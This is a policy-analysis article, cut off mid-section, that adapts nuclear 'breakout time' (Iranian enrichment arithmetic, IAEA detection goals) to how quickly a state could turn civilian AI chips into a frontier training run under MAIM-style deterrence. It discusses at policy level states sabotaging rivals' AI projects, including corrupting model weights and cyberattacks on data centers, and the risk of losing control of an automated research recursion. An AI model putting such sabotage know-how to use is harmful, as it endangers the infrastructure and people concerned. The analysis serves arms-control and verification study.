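# Breakout time in AI: how quickly permitted civilian AI could be turned into a frontier project

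## What is breakout time, and which parts of AI development does it concern?

Breakout time, a measure from nuclear arms control, is how long a state would need to make enough material for one nuclear weapon, starting from facilities it may lawfully run. It matters because a plant that makes reactor fuel can also make bomb fuel. A treaty that permits civilian nuclear power therefore lets its members acquire part of what they would need for a bomb, and their rivals want to know how long the rest would take. Negotiators used breakout time in 2015 to decide how much enrichment Iran could keep, and worry about how close Iran was to a bomb was part of the case for bombing its plants in 2025.

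AI has a similar overlap. The chips used to answer customers' questions can also train new models, and the companies that sell those models employ the people a government would want for a strategic project. This raises the question of how quickly a state could turn permitted civilian AI into a project that a rival would feel it had to stop. There is no agreed answer. It helps to work through the nuclear version first, because its inputs are mostly public and people have argued over them for fifty years.

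### Material, weapon and secret plant

The best-known estimates for Iran come from the Institute for Science and International Security, a Washington think tank run by David Albright, a former UN nuclear inspector. The institute's *Iranian Breakout Estimates and Enriched Uranium Stocks* defines breakout time as the time Iran would need to produce 25 kilograms of weapon-grade uranium. Weapon-grade uranium is about 90% uranium-235, the fissile isotope, compared with 0.7% in natural uranium. Those 25 kilograms are the finish line, the result that counts as a completed breakout. Choosing a different finish line changes the estimate, sometimes by a lot.

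A state that reaches this point does not yet have a bomb. The uranium leaves the plant as a gas, uranium hexafluoride, which the state still has to convert into metal and machine. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN body that inspects civilian nuclear plants, estimates in the 2022 edition of its *Safeguards Glossary* that this takes one to three weeks from pure compounds of highly enriched uranium, and three to twelve months if the state starts with uranium below 20%. Both figures apply to a state that has already built the conversion plant, rehearsed the process with substitute materials and made the non-nuclear parts of the device, and they exclude final assembly. Newspapers often blur the difference between having enough uranium and having a bomb. The Jerusalem Post article *Iran could have a nuclear weapon in 1 month* reported an Institute estimate that covered only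 the uranium, though it also noted that detonation and delivery need further work.

Breakout also assumes that the state uses plants the inspectors know about. It could instead enrich uranium at a secret plant, which analysts call sneak-out. In their 2007 National Intelligence Estimate, US intelligence agencies judged with moderate confidence that Iran would probably use covert facilities rather than known ones to make uranium for a bomb. An estimate based on the capacity of known plants does not account for secret ones. A state can also combine known and secret sites. In one of the IAEA's examples, a state takes declared spent fuel, reprocesses it at a declared facility without declaring the work, and makes plutonium metal at a hidden site.

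### The enrichment arithmetic

The IAEA defines a "significant quantity" as roughly the amount of nuclear material at which one can't rule out that a state could make a nuclear explosive, allowing for manufacturing losses. It is 8 kilograms of plutonium, 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium (20% or above), or 75 kilograms of uranium-235 in less enriched uranium. The 25 kilograms refer only to the isotope, so at 90% enrichment they correspond to 27.8 kilograms of uranium metal, about a tenth more than the Institute's threshold.

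Centrifuges do the enriching. Each one spins the gas so that the slightly heavier uranium-238 drifts outward, and a chain of them, a cascade, repeats the step until one stream is rich in uranium-235 and another is poor in it. Engineers measure the effort in separative work units (SWU). They give a kilogram of uranium with a uranium-235 share of $x$ the value

$$V(x) = (2x-1)\,\ln\frac{x}{1-x}$$

and the work is the value of the product plus the value of the waste, minus the value of the feed. Take natural uranium as feed, 90% uranium as product and waste at 0.3%. One kilogram of product then needs 218.2 kilograms of feed and leaves 217.2 kilograms of waste, so the work is 1.76 + 217.2 × 5.771 − 218.2 × 4.869, or about 193 SWU. For 27.8 kilograms that makes about 5,360 SWU.

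Breakout time is the enrichment work required divided by the plant's capacity. Iran's first-generation centrifuge, the IR-1, does about 0.9 SWU a year (an assumption; published estimates vary by machine and by year). The 2015 deal left Iran 5,060 of them for enrichment, which gives a capacity of about 4,550 SWU a year. The table shows breakout times for one significant quantity. Where the feed is already enriched, the calculation assumes the plant strips it back to natural-uranium grade, so nothing is lost between steps.

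| Starting material | Uranium needed | Work still to do | Share of work already done | Time on 5,060 IR-1s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural (0.7%) | 6,060 kg | 5,360 SWU | 0% | 14 months |
| Reactor grade (3.67%) | 840 kg | 1,460 SWU | 73% | 3.8 months |
| 20% | 129 kg | 430 SWU | 92% | 5 weeks |
| 60% | 42 kg | 114 SWU | 98% | 9 days |

Enriching uranium to 20% takes more than nine-tenths of the work of enriching it to 90%, because nearly all the unwanted atoms are removed early. A thousand atoms of natural uranium include about 7 of uranium-235, and enrichment consists mostly of removing the other 993. At 3.67%, about 190 atoms remain, including those 7. The total falls to 35 at 20%, 12 at 60% and 8 at 90%.

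A state can shorten the last step further by using more feed. If it leaves its waste at 20% enrichment instead of extracting more of its uranium-235, going from 60% to 90% takes about 49 kilograms of feed instead of 42, but only 62 SWU instead of 114. A large stock therefore lets a state enrich faster as well as make more bombs. These times exclude reconnecting the cascades, which is one reason serious estimates use simulations and operating data in addition to the formula.

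### How the 2015 deal bought a year

Before the deal, Iran had about 19,000 centrifuges installed, roughly half of them enriching, and several tonnes of low-enriched uranium. US officials put its breakout time at two to three months. The formula gives just under two months, not counting setup time. The Institute's worst-case estimate was 1.0 to 1.6 months if Iran used all of its stock of uranium enriched to nearly 20%, as IBTimes UK reported in *Iran can Make Uranium for Nuclear Bomb in Just One Month*.

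Under the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action, the July 2015 agreement between Iran and six powers, Iran agreed to enrich uranium with no more than 5,060 IR-1 centrifuges for ten years. For fifteen years it would enrich no higher than 3.67% and hold no more than 300 kilograms of uranium hexafluoride at that level. The Obama administration intended these limits together to keep breakout time to at least a year, and they roughly do. The 300 kilograms of gas contain 203 kilograms of uranium, enough for 6.7 kilograms of weapon-grade product, about a quarter of a significant quantity. Iran would have to make the rest from natural uranium. The total enrichment work is about 4,400 SWU, which 5,060 machines would do in a little under twelve months.

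The stockpile cap mattered as much as the machine cap. In 2019, after the United States had left the deal, Iran let its low-enriched stock grow past the limit but kept running roughly the number of machines the deal allowed. By late February 2020 the Institute estimated breakout time at 3.8 months, with a range of 3.1 to 4.6. That is very close to the reactor-grade row of the table, though partly by luck, since the Institute used different inputs.

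Opponents of the deal criticized the one-year yardstick by pointing to the deal's expiry dates, and Obama conceded in an interview with NPR in April 2015 that breakout time could shrink almost to zero around years 13 to 15. Others objected that the yardstick covered only known facilities, when a state would more likely build in secret. The agreement addressed this risk by giving inspectors extra powers, including oversight of centrifuges and their parts, so that Iran would struggle to equip a hidden plant, but the one-year figure does not account for that protection.

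The choice of a single bomb as the threshold is also debatable. A government that breaks out with one untested device invites attack before it has a deterrent, and might well wait until it could make several. The Institute has sometimes published estimates for more than one bomb's worth of material. Its *Analysis of IAEA Iran Verification and Monitoring Report* (2021) gave a worst case of one month for a first significant quantity, under three months for a second and under five for a third, part of which Iran would have to make from natural uranium.

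Breakout time also depends on the endpoint chosen. In September 2022 Albright, Burkhard and Stricker, in *Analysis of IAEA Iran Verification and Monitoring Report* (2022), put it at zero because they judged that Iran could build an explosive directly from its 60% uranium. A year later the same Institute's figure was 12 days, as Bernard reported in *Iran Could Have Nuclear Weapon in Just 12 Days* (2023). The two figures are consistent only if zero counts 60% uranium as bomb material and 12 days is the time to reach weapon grade, so the increase doesn't mean Iran had moved further from a bomb. Hors d'Oeuvres of Battle, a military blog, joked in *The 12 Day War Digestif* (2025) that analysts also factor in lunch and the position of the moon. The arithmetic is sound, but the joke is fairer as a criticism of how people quote it.

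### Timely warning

A breakout time is useful only when compared with the time others need to detect the breakout. The IAEA built its inspection schedule on this comparison. In the 2001 edition of its glossary, the IAEA says that detection time should roughly match conversion time, the weeks or months needed to turn a given material into bomb parts. Its timeliness goals are for inspectors to be able to detect an abrupt diversion of a significant quantity within one month for unirradiated plutonium or highly enriched uranium, three months for the same materials in irradiated fuel, and one year for low-enriched and natural uranium. These are planning targets and don't guarantee detection. For its accounting checks, the agency uses a detection probability of 90% when it wants a high one and 20% when a low one is acceptable, and it usually keeps the probability of a false alarm at 5% or below.

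Converting pure compounds of highly enriched uranium into metal takes one to three weeks, so an inspectorate that exactly meets its one-month goal can still arrive after the state has finished the metal. Albert Wohlstetter, an American nuclear strategist, criticized this weakness in "Spreading the Bomb without Quite Breaking the Rules" (*Foreign Policy*, winter 1976–77). He argued that a state could stockpile directly usable material under inspection, violate nothing, and be days or even hours from a bomb. Warning had to be timely, arriving while other governments could still act, and even perfect accounting would reveal missing material too late. He proposed keeping such material out of civilian programs, since stricter inspection would not lengthen the time a state needed to make a bomb.

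Congress adopted the phrase "timely warning" in the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Act of 1978. When US officials decide whether a country without nuclear weapons may reprocess American-supplied fuel, the Act requires them to give the most weight to whether the United States would learn of a diversion well before that country could make a bomb.

Inspectors in Iran made up for the gap by visiting more often than the goals required. *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked*, in The Business Times, describes near-daily inspections before June 2025. Monthly visits could easily have missed an entire 12-day breakout.

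### Breakout estimates and the strikes on Iran

By 17 May 2025 Iran held 408.6 kilograms of uranium enriched up to 60%, almost 50% more than in February, according to an IAEA report covered by the Associated Press in Fortune (2025). At about 42 kilograms per bomb (25 divided by 0.6), this was enough for nine bombs. In June 2025 the Institute estimated that the Fordow plant could produce a first 25 kilograms of weapon-grade uranium in two to three days, and enough for nine weapons in three weeks.

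US intelligence was meanwhile estimating a different interval, the time Iran would need to build a bomb, which it put at three to six months, JNS reports in *Iran still 9-12 months from acquiring nuclear weapon* (2026). Israel attacked on 13 June and the United States soon joined. They argued that Iran was getting too close to being able to produce a weapon, according to The Straits Times in *The status of Iran's uranium enrichment programme*. The IAEA said it had no credible indication of a coordinated weapons program. These positions could conflict even if everyone accepted the enrichment figures, because a short breakout time shows what a state could do, and the disagreement was about whether Iran had decided to do it and how dangerous the capacity was by itself.

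Estimates of what the bombing achieved then ranged from "several months" to "obliterated". *Disentangling the Five Key Questions on Iran's Nuclear Program*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, traced much of the confusion to people answering different questions, since rebuilding a program and building a weapon take different amounts of time. US analysts settled on an estimate of up to a year to build a weapon, and Reuters reported in *War fails to cripple Iran's nuclear capability* (2026) that two months of renewed war from February 2026 had not changed it. The true setback may be larger, because Israel killed leading Iranian nuclear scientists, and Albright told Reuters that while knowledge survives bombing, "know-how certainly can be destroyed". It may also be smaller. James Acton, a physicist at the Carnegie Endowment, guessed at less than a year, and perhaps much less, in an August 2026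 New York Times report summarized by the Israeli site Babli.

In the strict sense, though, nobody outside Iran can now calculate its breakout time with any confidence, because the inputs are no longer known. The IAEA could not report on the size, location or chemical form of the enriched stock, or on the state of the centrifuges, as the Institute noted in its *Analysis of IAEA Iran Verification and Monitoring and NPT Safeguards Reports* (2026). The last pre-war estimate of the 60% stock was 440.9 kilograms. Rafael Grossi, the agency's head, said in March that he believed a bit more than 200 kilograms remained in tunnels at Isfahan, which would be enough for nearly five bombs. The Straits Times calls the time Iran would need to restart enrichment an open question, but adds that with this stock it would need few machines. That is consistent with the formula, by which about 270 advanced centrifuges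 would finish one bomb's worth in a month if each does 5 SWU a year (again an assumption). US and Israeli officials say that Iran has moved thousands of centrifuges to a deep site called Pickaxe Mountain, as Sharifi reports in *Influential Iranian Officials Openly Call For A Nuclear Bomb*.

In November 2026 the agency told its members that it could not confirm that Iran had diverted no nuclear material. According to The Times of Israel, in *UN agency can't confirm Iran hasn't diverted nuclear material from peaceful activity*, the agency also does not know the exact location of a new enrichment plant at Isfahan, which its inspectors were due to visit on the day the bombing began. Because both the uranium stock and the centrifuges are unaccounted for, little distinction remains between breakout and sneak-out.

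### The vocabulary of AI computing

An AI model of the kind behind today's chatbots consists of a huge list of numbers, called weights, and a fairly short program that applies them. Training is the computation that sets the weights. In the first and usually largest phase, the developer repeatedly has the model predict the next token (a word or part of one) in a text and adjusts the weights to reduce the error. Post-training is any later training. It includes reinforcement learning, where the model attempts tasks such as writing a working program and the developer adjusts the weights to make successful attempts more likely. Inference is running the finished model to produce outputs, such as answers to customers' questions.

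Training and inference both run on specialized chips, mostly graphics processors or similar designs. Developers install thousands of these chips in data centers, buildings that supply power, cooling and fast connections between the machines. Developers measure the work in FLOP, where one FLOP is one arithmetic operation. A common approximation is that training takes 6 FLOP per weight per token and inference takes 2. Training a model with 100 billion weights on 10 trillion tokens therefore takes about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. If a model uses only some of its weights for each token, only those weights count.

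The time is calculated as it was for centrifuges. An Nvidia H100 chip performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second at the precision usual in training, and a well-run training job achieves perhaps 40% of that. Ten thousand H100s would finish the example training run in about 17 days. To do this calculation for a company or country, analysts convert its mix of chips into H100 equivalents, the number of H100s with the same computing speed.

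In a comparison with nuclear breakout, chips correspond to centrifuges, FLOP to separative work, and the weights of an existing model to already enriched uranium. The comparison identifies the parts of AI development that breakout concerns: the chips that serve customers, the commercial models that have already been trained, and the researchers who know how to use both. It works only up to a point, because a state that turns its 60% uranium into a bomb uses it up, whereas it can copy a file of weights with almost no effort and keep the original in service. Better methods also keep lowering the FLOP needed for a given level of performance, while physics fixes the separative work in a kilogram of weapon-grade uranium. Reinforcement learning blurs the line between permitted and forbidden work, since much of it consists of the model producing attempts, which is inference. AI also has no agreed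 amount of computation or capability equivalent to the 25-kilogram significant quantity for uranium.

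## What would count as breakout in AI?

No treaty limits how capable a country's AI may become, so breakout can't be defined as crossing a legal limit. The nearest substitute is the threat of sabotage. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argued in *Superintelligence Strategy* that great powers would deter one another from racing to superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than people at nearly all mental work, by standing ready to sabotage each other's attempts. They named this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang founded the data company Scale AI.

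### What MAIM deters

The regime targets any state's "aggressive bid for unilateral AI dominance". Rivals would fear that a state that kept control of its AI might use it to invent weapons that cancel their nuclear deterrent, for instance by locating submarines or stopping missiles. If the state lost control, everyone would be in danger, including its allies. Hendrycks and colleagues expect a rival to intervene in either case.

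They arrange the means on an escalation ladder. It starts with espionage, such as reading a developer's internal messages. Next comes covert sabotage, where insiders or hackers corrupt a model's weights or make chips fail more often. Above that are open cyberattacks on data centers and their power plants, then missile strikes, then attacks on targets unrelated to AI. They doubt that missiles would be necessary. They also doubt that a state could protect itself by building underground, since that would take three to five times as long as building an ordinary data center.

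They say they are describing an existing situation and deny calling for attacks. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, found it hard to tell whether the paper was a forecast or a recommendation. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, treats it as a forecast.

Hendrycks and colleagues want ordinary commercial data centers to be spared from sabotage. They write that inspections would lower the risk of "maiming datacenters that merely run consumer-facing AI services". They also imagine AI inspectors that examine a site's code and commands and report little more than whether it is creating "new destabilizing models". On this account, a data center becomes a target because of the work it does, regardless of which chips it holds. But a clean report covers only the day of the inspection, and the operator could start a different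 job the next day. How much that matters depends on the breakout time, which is how long the new job would take to produce something dangerous.

### Start, clock and finish line

An estimate of breakout time needs a starting point, a way to measure the time, and an end point. The starting point is whatever the state may do without provoking a response. Under MAIM, that means whatever rivals tolerate, which at present is almost everything, including the largest training runs. An estimate therefore has to assume some limit, for example that companies may serve customers with existing models but may not train bigger ones.

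Breakout time starts when the state decides to go beyond permitted activity. A state can prepare lawfully before that decision, which shortens a later breakout without counting toward its length. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) raises this problem for a treaty with a fixed end date, because developers who expect the treaty to lapse can spend its last months getting ready.

That leaves the finish line, for which there are four serious candidates.

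The easiest definition of breakout to calculate with is a completed training run above some number of FLOP. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) defines a compute threshold as a quantity of computing above which a violation becomes possible. Treaty drafters favor this kind of threshold. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes that the United States and China lead a coalition that restricts the scale of training and dangerous research, while people keep the AI applications they already have. A rival can work out from chip counts how soon a state could pass the threshold, but can't tell from the FLOP count alone how dangerous the resulting model would be.

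Matching the rival's best model is closer to what governments worry about. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* describes a scenario in which a state outside the treaty starts well behind, buys enough chips for a training run at the treaty's limit, and ends up roughly equal to the leading members. Under this definition, the capability required for breakout keeps rising unless the rival has stopped improving its models.

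Of the possible definitions of breakout, a lead long enough to be decisive fits MAIM best but is the hardest to quantify. Wildeford and Delaney question whether such a lead is likely. They put China about six months behind the United States, think it could steal American model weights to keep up, and expect that hardened nuclear forces would still deter a country with better AI. A commenter on their article replied that if progress sped up, a six-month lead would mean a much larger difference in capability. That seems right, but the length of a decisive lead then depends on the speed of progress, which nobody can state in advance.

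The last candidate is AI research that no longer needs people. Hendrycks and colleagues call this an "intelligence recursion" and illustrate it with 10,000 copies of an AI researcher, each working at 100 times human speed. They note that even if overall progress were only ten times faster, a decade of AI development would fit into a year. A state might reach this point without a new training run if existing models were good enough.

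### One breakout, four answers

The choice among these can change the answer from a month to several years. A model by Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, illustrates this. In the main scenario of *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan 2026), two countries agree to stop improving their AI. The leader stops once its models can do all machine learning engineering, and the follower is six months behind. Suppose the follower secretly continues from the first day, while the leader notices nothing and restarts on schedule after 36 months. The follower advances partly by its own research and partly by absorbing what the leader already knows, which closes about 11% of the remaining gap each month.

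| Finish line | When the follower reaches it |
|---|---|
| A training run of 10²⁶ FLOP | Month 1 |
| Level with the leader's paused model | Month 12 |
| Twelve months ahead of the leader | Month 24 |
| AI better than human scientists in every field | Month 48 if the leader never restarts |

Month 12 is Gan's figure, and months 24 and 48 come from solving Gan's equations for the follower after it overtakes the leader. The one-month figure comes from a separate calculation, because Gan doesn't count chips. That calculation assumes the follower has 100,000 H100s ready to train at 40% of their top speed. The last row is a proxy for automated research. AI better than every human scientist would certainly not need human researchers, though research might stop needing people somewhat earlier.

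By month 36 the follower is two years ahead, but its own research runs at about 13% of the leader's pace. Once the leader restarts, it passes the follower within about two months (again calculated from the equations) and reaches the most advanced stage first, at month 39.6. Gan points out that if a decisive breakout means reaching that stage first, the follower never achieves one. The follower succeeds only if a temporary lead is valuable in itself, for instance because it can use the lead before the leader overtakes it.

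Gan took the main inputs for these dates from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and describes those inputs as illustrative, so the dates are not forecasts. The size of the spread does apply beyond this scenario. Two analysts could agree about the chips, the researchers and the rate of progress, and still give breakout times that differ by a factor of ten or more because they define breakout differently.

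### The two timing relations

For a breakout that ends in a new model, the time is a sum:

$$T_{\text{breakout}} = T_{\text{preparation}} + T_{\text{conversion}} + T_{\text{training}} + T_{\text{post-training}} - T_{\text{overlap}}$$

Preparation covers what the state does before it reassigns any chips, such as choosing a team, assembling data and finding enough hardware. If the state has to build a data center, this can be the longest term. According to *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, which draws on data from the research organization Epoch AI, the fastest construction of a frontier data center so far took around four months, and the fastest one planned at gigawatt scale is due to take twelve. A state that already has a large inference fleet can skip that wait, so civilian data centers matter a great deal to the estimate.

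Conversion is the time needed to move customers off the chips and set the chips up for training. The training and post-training terms depend on the FLOP needed and the speed of the machines. The state can do some of these steps in parallel, with engineers cleaning data while operators clear the chips, so the overlap term subtracts the time that would otherwise be counted twice.

The formula needs adjusting for some finish lines. Catching up or building a lead may take several generations of models, so some terms are counted more than once. If existing models can already do the research, the training and post-training terms may fall to zero.

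The other relation says when a rival's warning is adequate:

$$T_{\text{breakout}} > T_{\text{detection}} + T_{\text{response}}$$

Detection delay runs until the rival has a finding it is willing to act on, and response time runs from then until it has carried out an effective answer. In an invented example, a state needs 4 weeks for preparation, 2 for conversion, 14 for training and 6 for post-training, with 3 weeks of overlap, so its breakout time is 23 weeks. If the rival needs 9 weeks to detect the project and 10 to respond, it finishes with 4 weeks to spare. Its response window, breakout time minus response time, is 13 weeks. If the state instead starts from a commercial model and cuts training to 6 weeks, its breakout time falls to 15 weeks and the response window to 5. The rival's detection delay and response time haven't changed, so it now finishes 4 weeks too late.

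Gan uses nearly the same condition, with drawing level as the endpoint. Gan mainly adds that a pause may be due to end before the rival could have detected the cheating and responded. The rival then restarts anyway, so it is exposed for less time. Gan also cites a 1989 US government assessment of how to verify START, the nuclear arms treaty then under negotiation with the Soviet Union. The assessment treated collecting information, judging whether the cheating mattered, and having countermeasures ready in time as separate tasks. The time spent judging belongs in the detection delay, and for AI it could be the longest part, because a government can't decide whether to risk a war from a satellite photograph of a busy data center alone.

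Adequate warning is a stricter test than deterrence. With Gan's illustrative payoffs, a 32% chance of catching a follower within its 12-month window is enough to deter it from cheating, because it would lose the benefits of cooperation if caught. The average time to a finding would then be about 31 months, far longer than the window. But a state that cheated anyway would succeed 68% of the time, and those odds are unlikely to reassure a government that expects to be dominated if the cheating works.

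### Where the nuclear analogy breaks down

The timing comparison carries over to AI fairly well. The threshold carries over badly.

The IAEA's 25-kilogram significant quantity is a convention, but it has a basis in physics, because a bomb needs a roughly known amount of material. No number of FLOP has a similar physical basis. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that there is "no clear finish line" for artificial general intelligence (AGI), the usual name for AI that matches people in all areas, because a model may master calculus before it can drive a car. They recommend watching for three capabilities instead, namely sophisticated cyberattacks, expert-level virology and fully autonomous AI research. These are better markers than AGI, but while an inspector can weigh uranium, a rival would have to test the model to know whether it had these capabilities.

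Better methods also reduce the computing a state needs to reach the frontier. If developers halve the computing needed for a given capability every year (a rate chosen for easy arithmetic), a model that takes 10²⁶ FLOP today will take 2.5 × 10²⁵ in two years, and a threshold fixed at 10²⁶ will no longer cover it. Regulators can lower the threshold, but then more countries and companies will have enough chips to break the rule. Koopmanschap and Barten examine when each enforcement method would stop working as the threshold falls, and conclude that finding hidden data centers would fail first.

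Model weights are easy to copy, so a rival can steal the model that a breakout produces, and the lead may not last. An AI project is also harder to destroy than a nuclear one. Bombing a centrifuge hall removes enrichment capacity, and seizing the uranium removes most of the work already done, but a developer whose data center burns down can load a backup of the weights elsewhere. *Refining MAIM* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that wants frontier AI development halted, notes that a developer can also return to the last good copy after someone tampers with a training run. An "effective" response might therefore only delay the project, which makes response time harder to define than it was for Natanz or Fordow.

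The analogy is weakest on the last point, that capability arrives by degrees. A state that enriches uranium from 60% to 90% has taken a specific step that inspectors can identify. But when a company makes its model better at coding, it also makes the model better at AI research, whether or not it meant to. MIRI adds that developers can't reliably predict how good their next model will be at a given task, and that post-training and better surrounding software can raise its abilities well after the main training run. So a country could approach automated research through a series of ordinary product releases, without ever deciding to break out. Its remaining breakout time would shrink, as Iran's did when its stock of enriched uranium grew, but Iran's stock exceeded a written limit, while this country would have stayed within the rules.

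Progress may also be very uneven. On Gan's full-speed path, going from automated engineering to AI better than all human scientists takes 18 months. The first half of the capability scale takes about 15 of those months and the second half about 3. If progress follows a path like that, defining breakout at even a slightly too advanced capability level would leave almost no time to respond.

### The dispute over the red line

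Wildeford and Delaney base their main objection on this gradualness. They argue that nuclear deterrence works partly because a nuclear attack is unmistakable. AI development has no equally clear event, so a state can advance in small steps, none of which seems worth a war. Governments also regard training a model as normal business and firing missiles at a data center as outrageous, and MAIM would require them to change their minds about both.

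MIRI goes further, describing an "extremely short 'breakout' distance" between an acceptable use, such as AI that writes software by itself, and a decisive advantage, such as a cyberweapon that disables a nuclear arsenal. It says that waiting until a rival deploys automated researchers would mean reacting at the last possible moment. It also argues that the plan is circular, because Hendrycks and colleagues expect the threat of sabotage to make rivals accept inspections, but a state can't credibly threaten to punish activity it can't see without those inspections.

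In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) reply that MAIM does have a red line, the intelligence recursion. They say sabotage is plainly justified if a huge fleet of AIs is building the next generation without people. David Abecassis of MIRI had argued that a recursion could run its course in days or weeks. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that in most projections it takes months to years to produce superintelligence, which would leave rivals plenty of time.

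They also argue that deterrence can work without a precise line. American generals have suggested that a destructive enough cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, without saying how destructive it would have to be, and nobody has taken down the US power grid. Courts also regularly enforce vague standards such as "reasonable." The authors accept that a threat tied to something as vague as "AGI" would fail, but think governments could start with a rough line and refine it through talks. If talks failed, governments would use small acts of sabotage to show where the line was.

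Ambiguity can make a cautious state hesitate, which is a decent argument for it as a deterrent, although an intact power grid is weak evidence, since most states have other reasons not to attack it. Ambiguity helps much less with warning. If the line is vague, a rival that sees suspicious activity must still decide whether the state has crossed it, and every week spent arguing about that adds to the detection delay.

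The dispute over months versus days matters more, and neither side settles it. "Months to years" would be ample if rivals knew about the recursion from the start and could respond within weeks. A rival that learned of it halfway through a six-month run, then spent two months deciding what to do, would have one month left to act. Hendrycks and Khoja partly allow for this by saying that inspections could support earlier red lines with wider safety margins if a recursion turns out to be too close to superintelligence.

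The hard part is deciding how much earlier to draw the line. Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection from the University of Pennsylvania's global policy center, considers traditional arms control ill-suited to AGI and suggests an "AI cartel" of leading powers that would separate military from civilian uses. That would help only if the separation held for longer than a rival needs to react. MIRI would draw the line earlier, at making advanced chips or at concentrating them in data centers large enough for frontier development. Rivals could see a state cross either line, and that state would still be a long way from superintelligence. But the largest commercial data centers already have that concentration of chips, so a line based on concentration would restrict the services that Hendrycks and colleagues want to leave alone.

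## How much civilian computing power exists, and how long would a frontier training run take on it?

No government or company keeps a public count of the world's AI chips. The most detailed estimates come from Epoch AI, which infers them from chipmakers' earnings, company disclosures, analysts' reports and news coverage. In January 2026, Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put total sales to date at more than 15 million H100 equivalents. Stanford's AI Index gave 17.1 million for early 2026, according to Business Today's *Hidden AI cost*. In May 2026, Josh You's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* gave a figure of around 20 million.

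All of these figures are probably out of date. If the 20 million is for the end of 2025 and the stock has kept growing by a factor of 2.6 a year, it reached about 32 million by the middle of 2026. This extrapolation could easily be off by several million, and it includes chips that companies have bought but not yet switched on.

Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026) compares chips by dividing each one's top speed in 8-bit arithmetic by the H100's, so Google's TPUv7 counts as about 2.3 H100s. This measure leaves out memory and how fast the chips exchange data, so two fleets with the same total can differ a lot in both.

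### Growth

Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* estimates that the total stock has grown by a factor of about 3.3 a year since 2022. Josh You's *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* reports that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024, down from roughly 6 in 2023. If sales keep growing at that pace, the stock will eventually grow at the same pace. Epoch AI sees signs of a further slowdown but can't distinguish them from noise, or from a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips.

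In the year to mid-2026, the 8-bit speed of the stock of AI chips rose 2.6-fold. Li calculates in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that the stock's capacity to run AI agents rose 4.6-fold. Capacity for agents grew faster because agents keep very long texts in memory, and newer chips have improved more in memory and communication than in raw arithmetic. The 4.6-fold figure is theoretical. When Epoch checked it on a real model, Kimi K3, Nvidia's GB300 chips delivered about half the predicted output, according to the Russian article *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026). The 2.6-fold figure is the better guide for training, but a state that only wanted to run existing models would gain more from the new chips than the H100 count suggests.

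Satariano, Mozur and colleagues, in *The impending, inescapable deluge of artificial intelligence*, project that the number of chips will double every nine months, from 20 million in August 2026 to about 200 million by the end of 2028. Their starting figure looks like either the older total or a count of physical chips, so the projection may be low in H100 equivalents. It also assumes more than two years of uninterrupted construction.

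### The United States, China and everyone else

Almost all advanced AI chips go through packaging plants in Taiwan, so customs records show fairly well where they end up. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* uses these records and data on domestic production to estimate that 72% of the AI computing power supplied since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, including chips China makes itself. The American share is rising. The Taiwanese journalist 何 (2026) reported in *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* that it was 78% of new capacity in the first half of 2026. China has about 18% of the world's AI chips by number, but many of them are slower models.

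The table applies those shares to the extrapolated 32 million. Its last column shows how much of the local stock a state would have to commit to put one million H100 equivalents on a single project.

| Location | Share of world stock | H100 equivalents, mid-2026 | One million as a share of local stock |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 72% | 23 million | 4% |
| China | about 10% | 3 million | about a third |
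| Everywhere else | 18% | 6 million | 17% |

The Chinese row is the least certain. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100 equivalents into China through 2025, with a median of 660,000, or roughly a third of the country's total. That implies a total of about 2 million at the end of 2025, which agrees with 10% of 20 million. But across the full range of smuggling estimates, the total could have been anywhere from 1.6 to 2.9 million. Records of individual Chinese clusters are even less reliable, and Federal Reserve (2026) staff treat them as lower bounds.

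A data center may also be controlled from a country other than the one it is in. Five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, by Epoch AI's count, and some of their data centers are abroad. Google alone holds about a quarter of the world total, while the whole European Union hosts less than 5%, according to *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026). The US government could therefore gain access to most of the world's AI chips by giving orders to a few companies, at least on its own territory.

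### The largest sites

Chips spread across a country are less useful for training than the same number at one site, because they have to exchange data constantly. Epoch AI found that the computing power of the largest single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. The largest that month was Google's site at Papillion, Nebraska, with 80,000 H100 equivalents. Colossus 1, built by Elon Musk's AI company, reached 200,000 in February 2025, and a site that Amazon built for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, had 300,000 by June.

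The largest AI data center is currently Colossus 2 in Tennessee. In *Huawei Horinger*, Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's data center at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has 81,000 H100 equivalents. Epoch puts that at 7% of Colossus 2, which implies that Colossus 2 has a little under 1.2 million. Epoch expects Horinger to reach 141,000 by early 2028. It infers such numbers from satellite images, cooling equipment and company statements, so its estimate could be well off for a site whose operator hides the cooling or the chip type.

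Liang (2026) reports in *US dominates world's largest AI data centers* that more than 60 very large AI data centers were operating or under construction in July 2026, only three of them in China. All the centers together represent about 12 million H100 equivalents, including some capacity that doesn't exist yet.

### Customers, experiments and final runs

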